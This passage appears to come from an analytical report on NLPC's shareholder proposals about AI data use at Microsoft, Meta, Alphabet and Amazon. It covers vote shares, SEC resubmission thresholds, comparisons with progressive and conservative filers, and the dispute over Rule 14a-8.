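Anima was the only one to give reasons. According to PRI, it argued that the report would benefit Meta and its shareholders because Meta itself treats data privacy as an important human rights issue and regulators were paying more attention to it. At Alphabet, it wanted to be able to judge the company's oversight while regulation was changing. These are ordinary ESG arguments, and Anima did not mention NLPC's warnings about intelligence agencies or censorship. PRI's members are committed to responsible investment, so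 they are not a representative sample, but the other results on the same ballots also suggest that most of NLPC's support came from outside the conservative movement.

| Shareholder proposal at Microsoft, December 2025 | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| Data operations in human rights hotspots | 27.48% |
| Human rights due diligence | 26.34% |
| AI data use (NLPC) | 13.36% |
| AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.75% |
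| Censorship risks of the European Security Program | 0.79% |
| Censorship in generative AI | 0.69% |

NLPC had endorsed both censorship proposals, but few other shareholders voted for them. The one on generative AI got 35.5 million votes, compared with 683.9 million for NLPC's own proposal. Even if everyone who voted for the generative AI proposal also voted for NLPC's, they would account for only about 5% of its votes.

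Microsoft reported that Reid Hoffman, the director NLPC wanted removed, won re-election with 99.07% of the vote, a better result than chief executive Satya Nadella's 93.46%. Hoffman received 48.3 million votes against him, so at least 93% of the votes for NLPC's AI proposal came from shares that were not voted against him. Most of the proposal's support evidently came from shareholders who wanted the report but did not want Hoffman removed.

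The two human rights proposals won about twice as much support as NLPC's. GeekWire reported that they followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology. One also had the backing of a major voting adviser and Norway's fund.

NLPC did better against other proposals at Alphabet. In 2026 its proposal came second of ten, behind one for equal voting rights, which won 31.10%. A proposal on AI-generated misinformation won 9.26%, or an estimated 28.6% of the outside vote. One on the governance of data privacy, a subject close to NLPC's, won only 6.01%. Two proposals from other conservative groups, on viewpoint diversity and politicised content moderation, won 0.16% and 0.21%. The founders' votes don't explain those two results, because the proposals' estimated shares of the outside vote were also below 1%.

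At Amazon in 2025, NLPC's proposal received 10.79% of the vote. A proposal for an independent assessment of how the board oversees AI's human rights risks received 10.27%, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*. Overall, NLPC's request draws about as much support as a moderately popular progressive AI proposal, which is very different from the support for other conservative proposals.

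### Whether the proposal can come back

Support of 10% or 12% is respectable for a first attempt, but a proposal needs 15% at its second vote. NLPC's proposal fell short of that at Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, so all three companies can now exclude it. NLPC could hardly argue that the subject had changed, since it made essentially the same request both times.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes the opposite, that the proposal can return in 2027. It gives the thresholds as 5% after one year and 15% after three, but the SEC's rule bases them on how many times a proposal has been voted on.

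Because a low result counts for three calendar years, Microsoft can exclude the proposal from its annual meetings through 2028, and Meta and Alphabet can do so through 2029. Apple and Amazon cannot yet exclude it on this basis, because NLPC's only vote at each company was well above 5%. If NLPC resubmitted the proposal at either company, it would need 15% to keep the right to a third vote.

The founders' votes were decisive at Alphabet. With all the Class B votes against it, the proposal would have needed about 47% of the outside vote to reach 15% overall, and it would need about 78% after a third vote, when the threshold rises to 25%. At Meta, NLPC would have needed at least 38% of the outside vote to reach 15%. If the thresholds applied only to outside votes, the estimated 37.6% at Alphabet would have met all of them, and even the low estimate for Meta would have exceeded 25%. At Microsoft,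 by contrast, NLPC fell short because ordinary shareholders voted no.

Alphabet and Meta may print the proposal anyway, since they have rarely tried to exclude shareholder proposals. According to Glass Lewis, Alphabet gave notice in 2026 that it meant to exclude one proposal, and Meta gave no notices. Amazon gave seven, and none of those proposals reached a vote, so NLPC might have more trouble at Amazon despite its stronger position under the threshold.

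Microsoft agreed in September 2026 to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026). The agreement protects investors if the SEC abolishes its rule, but it would presumably keep the present thresholds too. The human rights due diligence proposal at Microsoft won more than 26% in 2025, enough to meet even the highest threshold, and shareholders will vote on it again on December 8, 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

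## How NLPC differs from progressive investors and from other conservative filers

Alphabet's 2026 ballot allows the best comparison between NLPC and its rivals because investors of every political leaning filed proposals there. Alphabet (2026) printed ten shareholder proposals in its proxy statement for the June meeting. The table compares the six that bear most closely on AI governance, personal data or political bias.

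| Filer | What it asked for | Whose harm it stressed |
|---|---|---|
| NLPC | A yearly report on improper use of external data in AI | People and businesses whose data ends up in AI |
| Zevin Asset Management | A report on weak controls over user and cloud data | People whom governments watch, censor or target |
| SHARE | Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | Users and others whose human rights AI affects |
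| Vancity Investment Management | An outside assessment of how to reduce AI falsehoods | People whom AI misleads or defames |
| National Center for Public Policy Research | A report on the lack of viewpoint diversity among leaders | Employees and users with dissenting, mainly conservative, views |
| Bowyer Research, for the Heritage Foundation | A report on using tools from "politicized corporate partners" | Conservatives and Christians |

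All six filers, including a church pension plan and a human rights coalition, argued that the problem could cost Alphabet money. NLPC's principle that a company should serve its shareholders therefore does little to distinguish its proposal.

### What the progressive investors wanted

Zevin, a Boston investment firm, filed the proposal closest to NLPC's, asking how gaps in Alphabet's control of data could lead Google's services to facilitate "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" by governments. NLPC asks where the data behind Google's AI comes from, while Zevin is more concerned with what customers do with Google's AI and cloud services.

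Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) describes Google's work for the Israeli government under a cloud contract called Project Nimbus, and for the Pentagon's Project Maven, which applies machine learning to drone and satellite images. It also covers US immigration enforcement and Google's expansion in Saudi Arabia. Zevin begins with the harm to civilians, migrants and dissidents, which it judges by international human rights law, then turns to the cost to investors. Its examples of that cost include Iran's Revolutionary Guard naming Alphabet's Middle Eastern facilities as possible targets for drone strikes, and hundreds of Google employees urging the chief executive to refuse classified military work.

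Some of Zevin's evidence has the same weakness as NLPC's. A €50 million French fine and a US jury award of about $425 million show that privacy failures cost Google money, but both cases concerned Google's own handling of personal data, not misuse by a government customer. Zevin is more convincing about changes at the company. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to pursue certain harmful technologies, including weapons and surveillance tools. That October, Alphabet's board removed civil and human rights from the duties set out in two of its committees' charters.

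Zevin also had far more visible allies than NLPC. Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reported that more than 40 investors managing $1.15 trillion supported the proposal, and that Norway's sovereign wealth fund would vote for it. The coalition's own Alphabet shares were worth about $2.2 billion, or only 0.05% of the company. The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an investment adviser guided by Jewish values, urged shareholders to vote no, arguing that the focus on Project Nimbus singled out Israel. Zevin says its request applies to every jurisdiction.

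NLPC's proposal names no foreign customer, and it won about twice the share of the vote that Zevin's proposal did. Staying out of the argument over Israel may have helped, although the vote totals can't show that.

The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian group, filed on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. It wanted the audit committee's charter to make the committee formally responsible for AI, including risks to human rights. SHARE (2026) argued that the October changes had left no committee clearly in charge of those risks, while Microsoft, Meta and others had already given a committee responsibility for AI. It also cited a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant recorded private conversations without consent, which would have supported NLPC's proposal equally well.

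Alphabet's board replied that all its directors oversee AI and that a new Risk and Compliance Committee assists them. It did not explain why it had taken human rights out of the charters. SHARE's request resembles NLPC's campaign for independent board chairs more than NLPC's AI proposal, because the request and the campaign would both change who supervises management.

Vancity, an investment firm in Vancouver, asked for a third party to assess what more Alphabet could do about false information from its AI, while NLPC would let Alphabet write its own report. Vancity cited lawsuits from people and companies that said falsehoods from Google's AI had harmed them, and warned of a society where users can no longer tell what is authentic.

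NLPC is not the only filer whose campaign stretches its evidence. Vancity's proposal says that Google's AI search summaries have two billion users a month. It says separately that NewsGuard, a firm that rates the reliability of information, found Gemini spreading false claims nearly 17% of the time. Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026), an announcement from the campaign group that supported Vancity, applied the 17% figure to the search summaries instead and said billions of people used them daily.

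Organised labour raised AI with shareholders before NLPC did. In early 2024 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and disclose any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The federation was mainly concerned that workers might lose their jobs to automation or face biased hiring decisions. It also objected to training AI on copyrighted works and performances without consent or payment, a complaint similar to NLPC's. Its proposal won more than a third of the vote, about three times the share NLPC received at Apple a year later.

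### What the other conservatives wanted

The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank in Washington, asked Alphabet for an independent committee to report on "an apparent lack of viewpoint diversity" among directors and senior managers. AI barely features in the proposal. Its main figures come from the 1792 Exchange, a conservative group, which calculated that Alphabet's leaders had directed about $7.8 million to Democratic causes and $447,000 to Republican ones. The National Center also cited congressional testimony about a staff meeting after the 2016 election, at which the co-founder Sergey Brin reportedly called the result "deeply offensive". This is reasonable evidence that Alphabet's leaders lean left, but not that their politics harmed shareholders.

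Bowyer Research, filing for the Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, objected to Alphabet's links with the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC). Bowyer said the SPLC's list of hate groups wrongly equates mainstream conservatives and Christians with extremists. It also said the SPLC had helped with YouTube's policies on hate speech, but one of its sources for this was a 2018 news story. Alphabet answered that the SPLC is not part of YouTube's programme for flagging content, and that outside groups never decide what to remove. This leaves the proposal with little evidence of a current problem, though Alphabet did not say whether the SPLC had played a role in the past.

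Conservatives made a more direct complaint about AI at Microsoft in 2025. The resolved clause in PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation* asks how the company oversees the risks of AI biased against religious or political views, and whether such bias could affect people's "constitutionally protected civil rights". PRI classes the filer only as a "shareholder", so its identity is unclear. The constitutional argument is doubtful because the US Constitution's protections for speech and religion restrain governments, not private companies.

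The National Center filed a second censorship proposal on the same ballot. It concerned Microsoft's European Security Program, which offers European governments free help against cybercrime and relies heavily on AI. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Microsoft Shareholders Push for Stricter Oversight of European Security Program* (2025) objects that Microsoft's partners, including Europol's cybercrime centre, refer to combatting "online hate speech" and "harmful content". PRI's *European Security Program Censorship Risk Audit at Microsoft corporation* says the filer wanted a report on the risk of the programme "being utilized for censorship of legitimate speech".

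That is close to Zevin's concern that governments might use Google's technology to silence people, though the two filers have different governments and victims in mind.

NLPC's own AI proposal does not depend on a claim of bias against conservatives. A progressive who posts family photographs on Instagram has as much to lose from the misuse of personal data as a conservative. Investors can therefore vote for NLPC's report without accepting its view of Silicon Valley's politics. This is probably a large part of why the proposal wins so many more votes than the proposals about bias.

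### How much the two sides share

NLPC shares the principles of the conservative filers, but its request is closer to those of the progressives. NLPC and Zevin both asked Alphabet for a report, prepared at reasonable cost and omitting proprietary information. Both cited the lawsuit over Google's tracking of people who browsed in private mode and pointed to European privacy regulators. NLPC warned about Alphabet's "longstanding ties with U.S. intelligence agencies", while Zevin warned about its work for the Pentagon and immigration authorities.

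Although NLPC puts shareholders first, its resolved clause asks Alphabet to assess risks to "public welfare" as well as to the company's finances. In its own resolved clause, Zevin asks about risks to Alphabet, though the report it requests would have to examine how the company's services could contribute to abuses by governments.

Alphabet's board responded similarly to both filers, saying that its existing data controls and its Secure AI Framework, a set of security practices, already addressed their concerns. It also told NLPC that it keeps an auditable record of where the data for all its AI models and applications comes from and how it uses that data. If so, Alphabet already has much of the material for NLPC's report, which weakens any objection about cost. But the record is internal, so it doesn't give shareholders the information NLPC wants.

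Other filers on opposite political sides also cited the same evidence. Vancity and the National Center both pointed to the lawsuit of Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who accused Google's AI of spreading lies about him. Vancity used the case to argue that AI falsehoods create legal risk, while the National Center argued from it that a company whose leaders think alike is more likely to be sued.

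Like progressive investors, NLPC has also argued from human rights. At Procter & Gamble's 2023 meeting, it said the company's conduct in China was "incongruent" with its support for the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call on companies to avoid infringing people's rights. It asked the board to be more open about the company's vulnerabilities in China. NLPC was holding Procter & Gamble to a commitment the company had already made, whereas Zevin treats human rights law as a standard that applies to Alphabet regardless of the company's own commitments. Despite this difference of principle, the two organisations' requests were not very different.

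They do have different allies. Zevin and SHARE each led a group of co-filers, while NLPC filed alone.

### Whether privacy is a pretext

There is reason to suspect that NLPC uses privacy for political ends. It has campaigned against Reid Hoffman, a prominent Democratic donor, and two of its best-known congressional ethics complaints were against Democrats. On its page about its 2025 AI proposal to Microsoft, NLPC also invites whistleblowers to tell it about "DEI at your workplace" (diversity, equity and inclusion programmes). Its warnings that intelligence agencies might try to control the output of AI models could also be criticised as scaremongering, since it has no example of an agency doing so.

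NLPC's best reply to the charge that it mainly wants to attack liberal executives is its choice of proposals. It gets one place on each company's ballot, and at Meta and Alphabet it used that place two years running for a request that mentions neither party and favours neither side. A proposal about bias would have been the obvious choice for attacking those executives.

This reply isn't conclusive, because a group with purely political aims might also choose privacy to win more votes. It does show that the request can be separated from the motive. The charge of scaremongering is fair for some passages in the memoranda, but much less so for the proposal itself. Courts and regulators have repeatedly penalised Google and Meta over privacy, and Zevin, which has very different politics, relies on some of the same history.

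### The dispute over the right to file

Changes at the SEC have given NLPC and progressive investors a common interest. An early sign came during the October 2025 government shutdown, when Microsoft left a proposal for an independent chair off its ballot without waiting for the SEC staff's view. The proposal came from John Chevedden, an individual investor, and Microsoft's lawyer said it had arrived late. In Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan*, Chevedden says the company had broken an unwritten rule. NLPC also files proposals for an independent chair, more often than on any other subject.

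Cooley's *Microsoft Excludes Chevedden Proposal on Procedural Grounds Without No-Action Relief* points out that companies had always been free to exclude proposals without the SEC staff's agreement, but most had wanted that reassurance. It also describes a speech in which the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said a company should be able to leave out a non-binding proposal if it has a legal opinion that the proposal is not a proper subject for shareholders under state law. This argument could keep most shareholder proposals off the ballot, including NLPC's.

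After SEC staff largely stopped judging whether companies could exclude shareholder proposals in November 2025, some filers went to court, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026). The law firm BLB&G tells public pension funds that they must now rely on litigation and direct advocacy to protect their rights. Large pension funds can afford this more easily than NLPC can.

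Proposals still reached ballots despite the retreat. Glass Lewis thinks it may even have increased the number that went to a vote in 2026, although companies were much more likely to challenge individual activists than institutions.

The SEC staff's limits on exempt solicitation notices, announced in January 2026 while the agency was under Republican control, also affected filers unequally. The staff no longer accept voluntary notices, such as the one NLPC filed in 2025 to address Microsoft's shareholders. Investor Advocates for Social Justice could still file a notice in October 2026 in support of a progressive coalition's human rights proposal at Microsoft, because the co-filers together owned enough shares to make the notice compulsory. The group counted 56 filers with more than $300 million in Microsoft stock, up from $80 million a year earlier.

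In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. It had earlier planned only to "modernize" the rule and reduce the burden on companies, Jones Day reports. Instead, state law and each company's governing documents would determine whether shareholders can put proposals on the ballot. If a company left a proposal out of its proxy statement, the filer might still present it at the meeting. But the SEC would also give management more freedom in voting other shareholders' proxies on such proposals, unless those shareholders opted out. Management could then often defeat a proposal that few shareholders had seen.

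Progressive groups have campaigned against the plan. SOC Investment Group, which had filed a proposal about immigration policy at Alphabet, strongly opposes it. Protect Shareholder Voice's *Don't Let the SEC Silence Shareholders!* urged the public to send comments to the SEC by November 20. Investor advocates also fear a "race to the bottom" among Delaware, Texas and other states, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. On December 1, McRitchie (2026) published talking points in *Lobby Day* for meetings with members of Congress, using evidence from the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility and other investor groups.

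NLPC acted before the SEC published its plan. By May 1 it had filed a proposal at Procter & Gamble to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals, and similar proposals at Microsoft and Oracle followed. Mr. CorpGov, writing in September before Procter & Gamble's October 13 vote, called the first filing prescient. NLPC and the progressive groups both want shareholders to keep access to the ballot, but NLPC's method suits its principles better because it asks companies to guarantee the right themselves, which they could do even if the federal rule disappeared.

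Microsoft's settlement with NLPC preserves the right through 2027, so it presumably covers the annual meeting that December. NLPC gave up little by filing this proposal at Microsoft in 2026 instead of its AI proposal, because the 2025 vote allowed Microsoft to exclude the AI proposal through 2028. If the existing resubmission thresholds still apply, the settlement will expire before NLPC is entitled to resubmit its AI proposal. The human rights filers have more to gain from the settlement because their support in 2025 exceeded even the highest threshold.
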